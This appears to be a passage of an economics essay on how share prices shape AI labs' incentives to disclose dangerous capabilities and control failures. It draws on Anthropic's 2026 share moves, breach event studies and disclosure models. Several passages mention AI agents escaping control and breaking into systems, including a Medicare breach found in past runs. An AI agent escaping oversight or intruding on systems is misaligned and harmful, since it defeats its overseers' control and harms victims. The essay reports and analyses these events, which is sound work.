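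The bigger difficulty is that Thursday's 7.9% gain, which would be extraordinary for most large companies, was ordinary for Anthropic. Its typical daily move over the eight earlier days was also about 7.9%, if the gain of 1 and 2 December was split evenly between the two days, so the t-value is almost exactly 1.

That t-value depends on which days count as normal. The eight include 27 and 30 November, when rumours may already have been raising the price. Without those two days, the typical move falls to 4.7% and the t-value rises to 1.7, which is still not significant. Eight days also give an imprecise estimate. Under the usual assumption of normally distributed returns, the true typical move could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 15%. Waiting for more data would not fully solve the problem, because shares often become less volatile in the months after a listing and later days may be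 a poor guide to how much these shares normally moved in their second week.

### A frightening rumour and a milder announcement

Monday and Tuesday look like a natural experiment. Anthropic's shares jumped on Monday, while people were speculating that the company could break RSA-2048. By that evening it was clear that the announcement was about something much less urgent. If investors had bought the shares because they believed the speculation, they should have sold them on Tuesday.

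Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, noted that the shares were holding on Tuesday morning. By Wednesday's close they had gained another 5.0%. These gains alone don't show that investors never cared about the danger and were happy with any proof of skill.

The evidence does not support such a firm conclusion. If the rumour had caused all of Monday's market-adjusted gain of 14.4%, and the papers had then disproved it, the shares should have lost about 12.6% over the next two days. Instead, they gained 4.1% after adjusting for the market, a difference of nearly 17 percentage points. But the shares typically move 7.9% in a day, which implies about 11% over two days, so the difference has a t-value of only 1.5. Other buying could have offset a real reversal.

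Some of the reassuring news also came before Monday's close. A copy of the Reuters report is timestamped 12:26 p.m. in New York, and the original may be earlier. It described an announcement about post-quantum encryption and said a weakness there might have no immediate consequences. Wired had suggested that the announcement concerned lattices, not RSA. Investors who read either article had a reason to stop believing the more frightening story while they could still trade, but the shares closed at $106.45, near the day's high of about $107.

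Moreover, the lattice papers did not disprove the rumour, because they were about different mathematics. An investor could have reasoned on Tuesday that the Guardian's sources were describing something else, and would have been at least partly right. The government confirmed the next day that the labs had found weaknesses in cryptography that people were using. So the shares may have held up on Tuesday because investors did not care about the danger, or because some of them still expected the dangerous discovery to come out.

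Nor were the rumours the only possible cause of Monday's rise, since Amodei's second essay appeared that morning.

### Other reasons for the rise

Anthropic's shares rose about 52% between the close on 25 November and the close on 4 December, while the Nasdaq rose less than 3%. The daily market-adjusted returns over those six trading days sum to about 42%. If the four calmer days before the rally are a fair guide to normal variation, the t-value is about 3, slightly above the threshold of 2.8 that applies with so few days. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the whole rise, but the t-value overstates the evidence against it because the window starts at a low point that nobody could have identified in advance.

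Admiration for Anthropic's skill could explain much of the rally. A model that finds flaws that expert cryptographers have missed is probably good at other difficult work, which customers will pay for. This explanation fits every day of the rally, but partly because it would have fitted a rise after the rumour, the papers or the government's warning. Another difficulty is that the discoveries came from unreleased models, and the shares had fallen on 24 November, the day Axios reported on employees' fears of such models.

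The rally could also have been a rebound from the sell-off during which Anthropic listed. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia lost 14% on Anthropic's second day of trading, bringing its loss since 6 October to 47.5%. Anthropic's shares had fallen with other AI shares and might be expected to recover with them. Their first big gain came on Friday 27 November, the day before the Guardian's report. Reuters wrote that rumours had circulated for days, but the timing still makes a rebound the more likely explanation for at least that part of the rise.

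Anthropic rose on Friday 4 December, while Nvidia fell 7.8% after a report that it would miss the deadline for its quarterly filing. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 6.4%, according to 商业侦探社. A rebound does not explain Anthropic's rise that day, and cryptography doesn't explain it very well either, because there was more direct news about competition. Xinhua cites media reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, after a muted response to its latest model. Customers who were not choosing OpenAI might have been choosing Anthropic.

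Buying linked to index funds is another possible explanation for Friday's share price. 商业侦探社 states that Nasdaq had announced that Anthropic would join the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December. Funds that copy the index would then have to buy the shares whatever they thought of the company, and other investors could buy first in the hope of selling to them. But a day earlier, EconoTimes had written that Nasdaq had not confirmed Anthropic's inclusion and would name the additions on 11 December. Nasdaq could have announced the inclusion early, after the EconoTimes article, or the 商业侦探社 article, which is AI-generated, could be wrong. Traders may have expected the inclusion anyway, given Anthropic's size, but they would have had just as much reason to expect it in the week when the shares fell below $83.

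On the Monday of the rumours, Tangermann suggested in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* that investors might not care whether the discovery was practical or theoretical, because publicity alone could revive the shares. Trading was heavy. About 118 million shares had changed hands by early Thursday afternoon, more than a tenth of the shares in the offering. On Friday the value of trading reached $21.6 billion, the third highest of any US share, according to 商业侦探社. Publicity alone could explain the heavy trading, but so could important news about the company's prospects. Prices that rise on attention alone usually fall back when it fades, but a few days of trading are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

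Some of the buying may have been almost automatic. Investors who bet on a falling price borrow shares and sell them, and they must later buy them back. When the price rises, their losses can force them to buy quickly, which pushes the price up further. APA reported talk of such buying on Thursday, when several shares that had fallen sharply jumped. Options can have a similar effect, because a dealer who sells the right to buy Anthropic's shares at a fixed price usually buys some of the shares as protection and has to buy more as the price rises. If option trading was heavy, modestly good news could have produced a large gain. Measuring how much these kinds of buying contributed would require data on option positions and borrowed shares.

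### What the labs withheld

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the weaknesses before telling the public, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods, and the exact dates of their discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and promised stronger safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop cryptographic attacks.

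There are good reasons not to name the algorithm. Naming it could help attackers, and other labs may have models that can find the same flaw. Both companies are moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned, and other organisations need time to do the same.

But the secrecy makes the price reactions harder to interpret. Officials knew of the weaknesses before the public did, and independent cryptographers had drafts of the lattice papers from 16 November, three days before Anthropic's first day of trading. Outsiders cannot tell when the information first affected prices, whether anyone traded on it, or whether Anthropic already had the more serious findings when it sold its shares.

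Secrecy also spread the losses to people whom the flaw might not affect. Like JFrog's shareholders in July, Bitcoin's owners had to guess whether the news concerned them. They did not know whether the unnamed weakness was in elliptic curves, which Bitcoin relies on. If it is not, they lost money because the labs could not safely say so.

Bitcoin trades at weekends, so it gave the only immediate market reaction to the joint statement. The Rupture Brief, citing Bitcoin Magazine, reports that the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes. If Bitcoin typically moves 5% in a day, it moves about 0.2% in three minutes, so this 3.2% jump was more than ten times the usual move. The statement almost certainly caused it, which is a clearer conclusion than any daily price in this episode supports.

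By mid-afternoon the price had fallen back to about $43,200. Perhaps traders first noticed the statement that there was no immediate threat, then realised that the labs had not said elliptic curves were safe. But a fall of 3.4% over roughly three hours is only about twice the usual movement, so it could also be ordinary selling during a bad week.

Most of Bitcoin's fall that week is also harder to attribute than the three-minute jump. Bitcoin lost about $7,500 between Tuesday's close and Thursday afternoon, when the government's warning was new. It lost another $8,800 by midday Saturday, after AI shares had tumbled, though no new facts about encryption had emerged.

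### Candour or capability

Anthropic's shareholders gained from the episode, at least on paper. Thursday's rise of $9.26 a share added roughly $167 billion to the value of their holdings, based on the 18 billion or so shares implied by the company's valuation at the offer price. Bitcoin's owners had lost around $150 billion between Tuesday and Thursday afternoon, based on about 20 million bitcoins in existence. Anthropic does not have to compensate them, so their losses give its shareholders no reason to want less of this kind of research.

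Candour probably does not explain Thursday's gain, because Anthropic had not yet been candid about the serious findings. The agencies had referred only to American AI companies, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic had published the lattice papers and, with seven other companies, signed a statement supporting better encryption. Investors did not reward the signatories as a group. Microsoft fell 2%, and Cloudflare probably rose sharply because it sells security.

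Investors may have guessed that Anthropic was one of the companies involved. The rumours had named it, and APA described it as one of the drivers of the debate. Anyone who bought the shares for that reason was paying for a capability that Anthropic had not publicly confirmed. Anthropic confirmed it on Saturday, and investors could first trade its shares on that news on Monday 7 December.

Monday's price would be hard to interpret even in a quiet market. The joint statement confirmed Anthropic's skill, which should raise the price, but also revealed that OpenAI had matched that skill. It promised safeguards that could make the models less useful to some customers, and it calmed fears that might have led to strict new rules. Investors who had already guessed that Anthropic was involved would learn little from the admission itself.

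The order of events matters more for the incentive to disclose. Whatever part of the rally came from the cryptographic findings, Anthropic's shareholders received most of it while the company was still silent about the serious ones. If rumours and government warnings can raise a lab's value in this way, its managers can profit from a dangerous finding without publishing it.

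## The longer record from data breaches and software flaws

The AI disclosures of 2026 are too few, and the share prices around them too volatile, to show how investors usually respond when a company admits a danger. Companies have been announcing data breaches and software flaws for decades, and economists have run event studies on hundreds of these announcements. The figures below are estimated abnormal returns unless labeled raw.

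### Data breaches

Campbell, Gordon and colleagues (2003) studied newspaper-reported breaches at listed US companies and found an average CAR of about −2.0%, which was not statistically significant. Share prices fell sharply when intruders had reached confidential data, but did not move significantly after other breaches, such as attacks that only took a website offline. Stolen customer records can lead to years of lawsuits and lost business, whereas the damage from an outage mostly ends when the website comes back. The SEC cited this paper in its 2023 rule on reporting cybersecurity incidents, according to the University of North Dakota's *Nistler CoBPA Faculty Research* (2023).

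*The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that breached companies lost 2.1% of their value within two days, while companies selling security technology gained about 1.4% on average. CrowdStrike and its competitors gained much more in the second half of 2026.

Later studies disagreed about whether breaches cost shareholders anything. *Market Reactions to Information Security Breach Announcements* (Kannan, Rees and Sridhar, 2007) found no significant losses, even after dividing the breaches by type, company and period. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou did find significant losses, though they were smaller after September 2001.

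Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, found a statistical reason to doubt that these incidents lower share prices. They narrowed 106,248 news headlines to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. The average cumulative abnormal return (CAR) over the window [-1,+1] was about −0.8%. For the 126 incidents at companies with complete price records, the ordinary t-value is −2.6. It shrinks to −2.1 after a correction for the correlation between companies' returns, and to −1.2 after a further correction for volatility. The volatility correction matters because share prices swing more than usual, in both directions, after an incident.

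A t-value of −1.2 implies a standard error of about 0.7%, so the true average could be anything from a loss of about 2.2% to a gain of about 0.5%. The result therefore doesn't show that breaches are harmless to shareholders. Data breaches alone had an average loss of 1.3%, with a t-value of −1.9. Maréchal and colleagues compared eleven types of incident, so even if no type mattered, there was roughly an even chance that at least one would have a t-value that extreme. But Campbell and colleagues had found the same pattern in much older data, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The 5.2% loss that Maréchal and colleagues report for health companies is less certain, with a t-value of only −1.6.

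### Incidents that companies had to report

All these studies relied largely on incidents journalists had noticed. Under the SEC's 2023 rule, a listed company must report a cybersecurity incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. Ostertág and Stanek's *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices* followed share prices after 48 such filings made between December 2023 and June 2025.

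They measured raw returns from the closing price on the day of the filing and compared these with the return on a fund for the company's sector, rather than fitting a market model. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their sector averages and leave out four filings by industrial companies.

| | 5 days later | 10 days later | 20 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 filings, raw | −3.1% | −4.4% | −2.7% |
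| All 48 filings, minus sector fund | −3.1% | −4.9% | −4.2% |
| Without industrial companies, raw | −1.4% | −2.2% | −0.3% |
| Without industrial companies, minus sector fund | −1.6% | −2.8% | −1.9% |

Four filings account for more than half of the average raw fall after five days. Some of the companies also had worse problems than the incident they disclosed. Shares in Meta Materials, for example, fell nearly 62% on the eighth day for reasons not directly linked to the incident, and the company went bankrupt soon afterwards. Ostertág and Stanek count amended filings separately, so the 48 filings cover fewer than 48 incidents.

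The measured falls may still understate the reaction, because measuring from the close on the filing day misses any reaction earlier that day. But they are an average for incidents that companies had judged to be material, so they should be larger than the average for all incidents.

### Flaws in a company's own products

A software flaw resembles a dangerous AI model more than a data breach does, because the danger lies in the product and falls mainly on its users. *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors* (Telang and Wattal, working paper 2005, journal article 2007) covers 146 announcements, from January 1999 to May 2004, of flaws in the products of 18 listed vendors. Telang and Wattal fitted a market model against the Nasdaq over 160 days and measured the abnormal return on the day of each announcement.

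| Announcements | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|
| All 146 | −0.63% |
| Severe flaws | −0.76% |
| Less severe flaws | −0.04% |
| Patch available | −0.37% |
| No patch available | −1.49% |
| Vendor found the flaw | −0.95% |
| Someone else found the flaw | −0.47% |

The average loss of 0.63% has a p-value of 0.01, meaning a result this extreme would occur about one time in a hundred if announcements had no effect. The dollar loss is large, about $860 million per announcement, because Microsoft and other very large companies dominate the sample. Over longer windows, the average stays negative but soon becomes statistically insignificant because of noise.

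Having a patch, a repair that customers can install, made the clearest difference. In a regression that compares announcements by the same vendor and controls for the flaw's other characteristics, the vendor's stock return was 0.83 percentage points higher when a patch was ready (p = 0.04). The return was 0.6 points lower for severe flaws than for others, though this estimate is less certain (p = 0.1). About three quarters of the announcements came with a patch. The paper's text gives 76% and two of its tables give 24%, but only 76% is consistent with the overall average.

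These results give vendors a reason to delay an announcement until they have a patch, and the delay also protects customers from attackers. But investors did not treat vendors better for finding their own flaws. Telang and Wattal concluded that a vendor may be better off fixing a flaw quietly in a routine update and announcing it only if someone else reveals it. Customers would then have no special reason to install the update quickly.

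### The breaches nobody announced

An event study can include only events that became public. If companies announce their minor breaches and hide the serious ones, the average loss after an announcement will understate what a serious breach would cost.

Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne tested whether companies under-report cyberattacks. Their summary, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), separates attacks from 2010 to 2015 that companies disclosed themselves from attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Hackers revealed some of these withheld attacks themselves, as when they published passwords stolen from LinkedIn.

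| | Three days | One month |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed the attack | −0.3% | −0.72% |
| Outsiders discovered it | −1.5% | −3.56% |

The loss was about five times as large when outsiders discovered the attack as when the company disclosed it. Either the hidden attacks were worse, or investors were also punishing the concealment. Amir and colleagues checked two measures of harm that do not depend on share prices: companies' own damage estimates and an index based on the type and number of records stolen. The hidden attacks were more severe by both measures, which supports the first explanation but does not rule out the second.

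The difference matters to a manager who has just learned of a serious attack. Suppose the company would lose 3.56% of its market value if outsiders discovered the attack. If the whole loss reflects the attack's severity, disclosure would also cost 3.56%, so silence is cheaper on average whenever the attack might escape discovery. If the attack itself would cost only 0.72% and the rest is a penalty for concealment, silence is cheaper only when the chance of discovery is below about 20% (0.72 / 3.56). The truth is probably in between, but the returns alone are not enough to determine where.

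Attacks that nobody discovered are missing from both rows. Public companies disclosed about 300 attacks in those years, while a Verizon report counted more than 20,000 data breaches in the US private sector. The totals are not directly comparable, since most private-sector companies are not publicly listed and many breaches are trivial, but the gap is large enough that public companies could have left many attacks undisclosed. Amir and colleagues estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors already see a 40% chance that one has happened.

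Gatzlaff and McCullough (2010), in *The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth*, studied 77 announced breaches between 2004 and 2006 and found that the stock market reacted more negatively when the company was less forthcoming about the details. Investors may have been rewarding candour, but companies with more embarrassing details may also have been more likely to leave them out.

### Zcash and a past that nobody could check

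Sometimes a company or developer cannot supply the details, because nobody knows whether anyone used a flaw before it was fixed. *Pricing the Unprovable* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies such a case in the cryptocurrency Zcash, whose token is called ZEC. Zcash users can make hidden payments inside a "shielded pool". Outsiders can see coins enter and leave the pool but not what happens inside.

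In June 2026, Zcash's developers revealed in stages that they had repaired a flaw in Orchard, one of these pools, that could have let someone counterfeit coins. The software lets no more coins leave a pool than its recorded balance, so counterfeits could not increase the total supply. But if a counterfeiter withdrew coins first, too few would remain for all the genuine owners.

Cha and colleagues describe the remaining risk with a simple formula:

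z = θ(1 − q)

Here θ is the share of coins exposed to the flaw, and q measures how far public evidence rules out past abuse, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. The result, z, is the largest share that could turn out to be missing. If a fraction m of the owners leave before anyone knows the truth, the worst case for those who stay is that each coin is backed by only

1 − z / (1 − m)

If z is 10% and nobody leaves, each coin still has 90% backing. If half the owners leave, the whole loss falls on the other half, whose coins then have only 80% backing. Owners therefore have a reason to leave early even if they think abuse was unlikely. A repair prevents future counterfeiting but does not reduce z, because it doesn't show whether anyone counterfeited coins before the repair.

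The table shows ZEC's CARs around four announcements. Cha and colleagues estimated them from hourly prices, using Bitcoin as the market.

| Announcement | 24 hours before | 24 hours after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June: first notice | +5.2% | +18.5% |
| 3 June: repair complete, no evidence of abuse | +18.5% | +1.4% |
| 3 June: Zcash Foundation confirms this | +14.8% | +1.6% |
| 4 June: past abuse unlikely, but impossible to rule out | −13.4% | −16.2% |

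The price held up after news of the repair but fell when the developers admitted what they could not prove. Withdrawals followed the same pattern. In the 24 hours after the admission, 175,568 more ZEC left the shielded pools than entered them, about 49 times the usual daily amount. A third of that came from a single block of 20 transactions, but the rest was far above normal.

This fits the idea that uncertainty about the past lowered the price more than the flaw itself did, but ZEC had already lost about 21% relative to Bitcoin between midnight and the admission, so the admission cannot have started the fall. Investors also learned more from the 4 June post about how serious the flaw was, and may have reacted to that. The 18.5% rise does not show that investors were unconcerned about a known flaw, because the first notice was titled "Coordinated Zcash network upgrade underway" and they may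 have learned little from it about the danger.

The result also depends on the method. A fall of 16.2% was larger than any in the comparison period before the discovery, but the result narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance once adjusted for the number of tests. When Cha and colleagues used Ether, another cryptocurrency, as the market benchmark and measured the first three full days after the admission, the CAR was +1.5%.

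The researchers also tried to separate the effects of loss and uncertainty across 40 security events, but could not. Events with larger reported losses usually left more unresolved too, partly because the researchers often had to estimate loss and uncertainty from the same figure. Zcash therefore remains a single suggestive case. It is also an unusual one, because Zcash holders could withdraw within hours and had an unusual reason to hurry.

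### Safety records at US mines

Most of this research measures what disclosure costs shareholders. A study of US mines examined whether disclosure makes anyone safer. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) rule, which implements part of the Dodd-Frank Act, required listed mine owners to include safety violations and deaths in their regular financial reports. Owners also had to file a Form 8-K when they received certain serious orders from the mine safety regulator.

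*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of showing investors mine-safety records that were already public elsewhere. It compared mines whose owners had to file reports with the SEC with mines whose owners did not. In a conference version, injuries and citations for violations each fell by about 11% at the SEC filers' mines relative to the others. An earlier draft put the fall in injuries at 13%, according to Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*.

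Productivity fell as well, which suggests that the owners reduced injuries by slowing work or putting more labour into safety. The fall also makes it less likely that they merely found ways to record fewer injuries. However, listed companies may have faced other pressure to improve in those years, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of that pressure from the effect of the rule.

The price reactions were small. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, an early version of the study, links a filing about an imminent-danger order to a 0.39% loss in the company's value. Conduct can therefore change substantially even when the price drop on any one day is hard to detect. Managers may respond to repeated small losses, questions from shareholders or embarrassment, and the study cannot fully separate these motives.

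### From breaches to AI

Effects this small suggest that an ordinary reaction in a lab's own shares will be hard to detect. Suppose that an incident disclosure typically lowers a lab's share price by 0.8% over three days, the average Maréchal and colleagues found for cyber incidents. If Anthropic's shares stayed as volatile as in their first weeks, a researcher would need nearly 1,200 such disclosures to reach a t-value of −2. For a large, stable company whose unexplained daily moves are about 1.5%, about 42 would be enough.

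The problem of missing cases also applies to AI, where it is probably worse. A data breach can become public even if the company stays silent, because victims may notice it and hackers may boast about the stolen data or offer it for sale. When a lab finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, there is no victim to notice, so outsiders may never learn of it unless an employee or a government reveals it. The disclosures of 2026 could therefore be unrepresentative of what labs know, just as announced breaches are unrepresentative of all breaches.

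After an agent escapes, a lab may be able to close the gap in its controls but, like Zcash's developers, be unable to rule out earlier use. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching billions of past runs. If investors dislike this uncertainty more than a repaired fault, a lab has a reason to announce that it found no evidence of harm without saying how much it could not check.

The mine study is encouraging evidence for mandatory disclosure, but government inspectors recorded violations at the mines regardless of what the owners wanted. A lab that does most of its own testing could reduce the number of incidents it has to report by testing less.

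Repairs also differ. A software vendor can improve its product with a patch and keep selling it. A model's ability to find flaws is often part of what customers want, so a lab that removes that ability, or restricts access to the model as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, may lose sales.

The largest difference is that a breach or a flaw reveals a weakness in the company, while a capability disclosure also reveals a strength. Event studies of breaches and flaws mostly measure how much value the company lost, so the breach studies are a better guide to incident disclosures, which reveal a failure of control, than to capability disclosures. But an incident can also reveal a strength, because when agents break into a well-defended company, investors learn what else those agents might be able to do.

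## How share prices enter a lab's decision to disclose

A manager who fears that an announcement will lower the share price also needs to know what the price will be if the company stays silent. That depends on what investors conclude from silence, which economists worked out in simple models, mostly in the 1980s. Unless stated otherwise, the numbers below come from those models or from invented examples, and are not estimated abnormal returns or reported price moves.

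### Unravelling

The oldest of these arguments, which economists call unravelling, holds that silence does not protect a company at all. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with boxes of apples. A closed box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers know that the seller has counted them. The seller may leave the box unlabelled or write "at least three" on it, but may not lie. Buyers should conclude that an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have gained by mentioning them. For the same reason, buyers should also conclude that a box labelled "at least six" contains exactly six. The seller therefore does best by printing the true number.

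Suppose each lab knows its true value, and investors know only that it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A low value means that the lab's tests found something bad. If every lab stays silent, investors pay the average, 0.5, so any lab worth more than 0.5 gains by proving its value. The labs that are still silent are then worth 0.25 on average, so those worth more than 0.25 have a reason to disclose too. The price of a silent lab keeps halving until only a lab worth nothing has no reason to disclose.

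Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who knows several facts about a product. The proof requires that buyers can check each fact and the salesman's claim to have reported everything he knows. Outsiders can rarely check that claim when an AI lab makes it. Milgrom also found that when buyers have time for only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones.

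Suppose a lab runs ten independent safety tests, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1, and publishes the best three. Those three will average about 0.82, even though all ten average 0.5. Investors who know there were ten tests can correct for the selection. The third-best score is about 0.73 on average, so the seven unpublished scores lie between 0 and 0.73 and average about 0.36, which brings the overall average back to 0.5. Investors who think the lab ran only three tests will take 0.82 as the average of all its tests. The number of tests can therefore matter as much to investors as the published results.

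### A cost of disclosure

Real companies keep plenty of secrets, so later economists looked for what stops the unravelling. In 1983 Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure, c, which can stand for the expense of having outsiders check a claim or the advantage competitors gain from hearing it. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out a version of the model for students at Stanford.

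A lab that discloses keeps v − c. If all labs below some threshold v* stay silent, investors value them at their average, v*/2. A lab exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

v* − c = v*/2, so v* = 2c

If disclosing costs 0.1, the threshold for disclosure is 0.2. A lab worth 0.15 would keep 0.05 after disclosing, but investors value a silent lab at 0.1, so the lab stays silent even though everyone knows that silence is a bad sign. If the cost is 0.5 or more, no lab discloses.

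A higher disclosure cost therefore means more silence, as *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) notes in its summary of Verrecchia's work. More precise information means less silence, because withholding it does the company more harm. Larger stakes also reduce silence. If values ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1 and the cost were still 0.1, the threshold would still be 0.2, but only a tenth of labs would fall below it instead of a fifth.

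In the model, disclosure cannot raise prices on average, since investors who reason correctly pay 0.5 for the average lab whatever the labs reveal. When disclosure costs 0.1, four fifths of labs disclose, so the average lab spends 0.08 on disclosure. Smith points out that a company would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose, which would save the 0.08. But a commitment to disclose everything would cost 0.1, only 0.02 more than deciding case by case. A lab that already publishes most of its good results would therefore lose little on average by promising to publish the bad ones too, provided that bad news costs no more to disclose than good news.

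### Doubt about what the lab knows

Silence is also easier to excuse if the lab may have nothing to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) and *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) study this possibility. Suppose again that disclosure is free, but that there is only a probability q that the lab has tested its model and knows v. A lab that has not run the tests cannot prove that it does not know v.

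If informed labs below a threshold t stay silent, investors face two kinds of silent lab. Uninformed labs make up 1 − q of all labs and are worth ½ on average. Labs hiding bad news make up qt and are worth t/2 on average. The price of a silent lab is the average over both groups:

P = [(1 − q) × ½ + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

An informed lab at the threshold is worth t and does equally well either way, so P = t. Substituting t for P and rearranging gives

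qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

The table shows the result for three values of q, with the last three columns as percentages of all labs.

| Probability that a lab is informed | Threshold, and price of a silent lab | Disclose | Know bad news and hide it | Do not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 29% | 21% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
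| 0.99 | 0.091 | 90% | 9% | 1% |

When investors know that labs test their models regularly, a silent lab can't easily convince them that it has no results to report. As q, the probability that a lab has test results, rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a silent lab's share price falls from 0.414 to 0.240, and labs with moderately bad results start to disclose them.

However, the proportion of labs that knowingly hide bad news rises slightly, from 21% to 22%, because more labs now know about their own problems. The labs that remain silent are the ones with the worst results. In this model, hiding becomes much less common only when testing is nearly universal.

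Testing puts pressure on a lab to disclose only if outsiders know that it took place. If a lab tests every model but investors think there is only a 50% chance that it has done so, they will still value its silence at 0.414, and the lab can hide any result worse than that.

### Skill and danger in the same announcement

So far each lab has had a single number to disclose, and a higher number has always been better. News of a dangerous capability, however, affects the lab's value in two ways. The skill raises the revenue that investors expect, while the danger raises the expected cost of liability, regulation and delay. The change in the lab's value is the increase in expected revenue minus the increase in expected cost.

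Dutta and Trueman (2002) studied a manager who can prove facts but not what they imply for the company's value, and so is unsure how investors will interpret them. A lab with a dangerous model is in this position. It can prove that the model found thousands of software flaws, but some investors will expect the model to attract customers and others will expect it to be banned.

In the following invented example, a lab is worth 100 and investors suspect nothing. The table shows what would change if the lab disclosed a dangerous skill, or a failure of control such as an agent's escape, instead of staying silent.

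| | Dangerous skill | Failure of control |
|---|---|---|
| Expected revenue | +6 | +1 |
| Expected liability, regulation and delay | −4 | −6 |
| **Lab's value** | **+2** | **−5** |
| Everyone else | −3 | +8 |
| **Total** | **−1** | **+3** |

Disclosing the failure brings in a little revenue because an agent that escapes must be capable. In this example, announcing the skill harms others because attackers and less careful developers learn that it is worth pursuing. Admitting the failure helps other labs check their own controls and helps victims protect themselves.

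A lab that cares only about its share price will announce its models' skills and hide their failures, although society as a whole would be better off if it did the opposite. This is an inference from the theoretical model, not a finding about any real lab, and it depends on the numbers assumed. Announcing a skill can help others if it gives defenders time to prepare, as Anthropic intended with Claude Mythos, and a detailed report of a failure can harm them if attackers can copy the method before anyone repairs the fault.

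Whatever the numbers are, the "everyone else" row affects the lab's incentives only if investors expect the lab to pay for the harm.

Investors' suspicion would weaken a lab's incentive to hide a failure. If a confirmed failure would lower the lab's share price by 5, and investors already think there is a 40% chance that the lab is hiding one, the price has already fallen by 2 and an admission lowers it by only 3 more. An admission leaves the price unchanged only if investors are already certain of the failure. Expectations also reduce the reward for announcing a skill. If a confirmed skill would raise the price by 2, and investors think there is a 40% chance that the lab has it, the price already includes 0.8 of that gain and the announcement adds only 1.2.

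The events of 2026 support this only loosely. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins in stages, as a lab reluctant to admit failures would, but a long investigation would produce the same pattern. Anthropic's shares rose in December before the company had confirmed its part in the cryptographic findings, so if investors were rewarding its skill, they did so without an announcement from the company.

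### Claims that outsiders cannot check

The apples in Grossman's example are easy to count, but when a doctor claims to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world", nobody can say exactly what would make the claim true. When a lab announces that a model is too dangerous to release, and withholds its methods for good reason, its claim is more like the doctor's than the apple seller's. Any lab could make the same claim, so investors should discount it, and an honest lab then receives too little credit for a real discovery.

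An admission of failure needs less proof, since few companies would invent an embarrassing accident. A lab's account of how far the failure went is harder to believe. Outsiders who accept that an agent escaped may still doubt that it reached only five datasets, or that the lab has found every other case.

*Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986), which explains why managers reveal some information and keep the rest secret, also assumes that managers can make verifiable statements. Dye noted that managers learn much of what they know about a company from reading and drafting budgets. An AI lab's equivalent would be test results and records of what its agents did. An auditor or government official with access to these could confirm a lab's claim without publishing the dangerous details.

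Grossman also suggested that sellers who cannot prove quality can offer a warranty. A car maker may be unable to show that a car is well built, but it can promise to pay if the car breaks down. If it offers less than a full warranty, buyers should suspect that the car is poor. A lab could similarly promise to compensate anyone harmed by its models, and investors and customers could learn from a refusal.

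Such a warranty would be credible for a break-in that costs a few million dollars to clean up. It would fail for catastrophes, the dangers outsiders would most like to know about, because the lab could pay no more than its assets and insurance would cover. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

### Rivals and regulators

A lab that announces a new ability tells its rivals that the ability is possible. This can save them months of work on approaches that fail, even if the lab publishes no methods. Smith stresses that the incentive to disclose depends on how rivals respond. The lab gains from announcing the ability if the news shows a lead that rivals can't match, because they may then invest less. But if the news shows that any sufficiently good model can do the same, rivals will invest more, and secrecy becomes valuable.

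Smith also describes a 1990 model by Darrough and Stoughton in which a company wants to keep a competitor out of its market. When the competitor will probably enter anyway, the company has little to protect, so it discloses everything to please investors. It discloses less when its news could change the competitor's decision. Frontier labs already pursue many of the same abilities, and Anthropic and OpenAI separately found cryptographic weaknesses. Fear of encouraging a rival may therefore give either lab less reason to stay silent than if it were the only one working on the problem.

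Governments' responses could matter more. In another 1990 model that Smith mentions, by Wagenhofer, good news can lead an outsider to act in a way that hurts the company, so the company may disclose only moderate values. Smith's examples concern competitors, but the outsider could also be a regulator.

To see how this would work, let v measure the value of a lab's skill before any restrictions, and assume that every lab knows its own v. Suppose that the government restricts any lab that reveals a value above 0.8, and that the restrictions cost it 0.6. Even the most capable lab would be left with 0.4. If all labs above 0.8 stay silent, they join the weak labs below some threshold a. The price of a silent lab is then

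a = (a²/2 + 0.18) / (a + 0.2), so a ≈ 0.43

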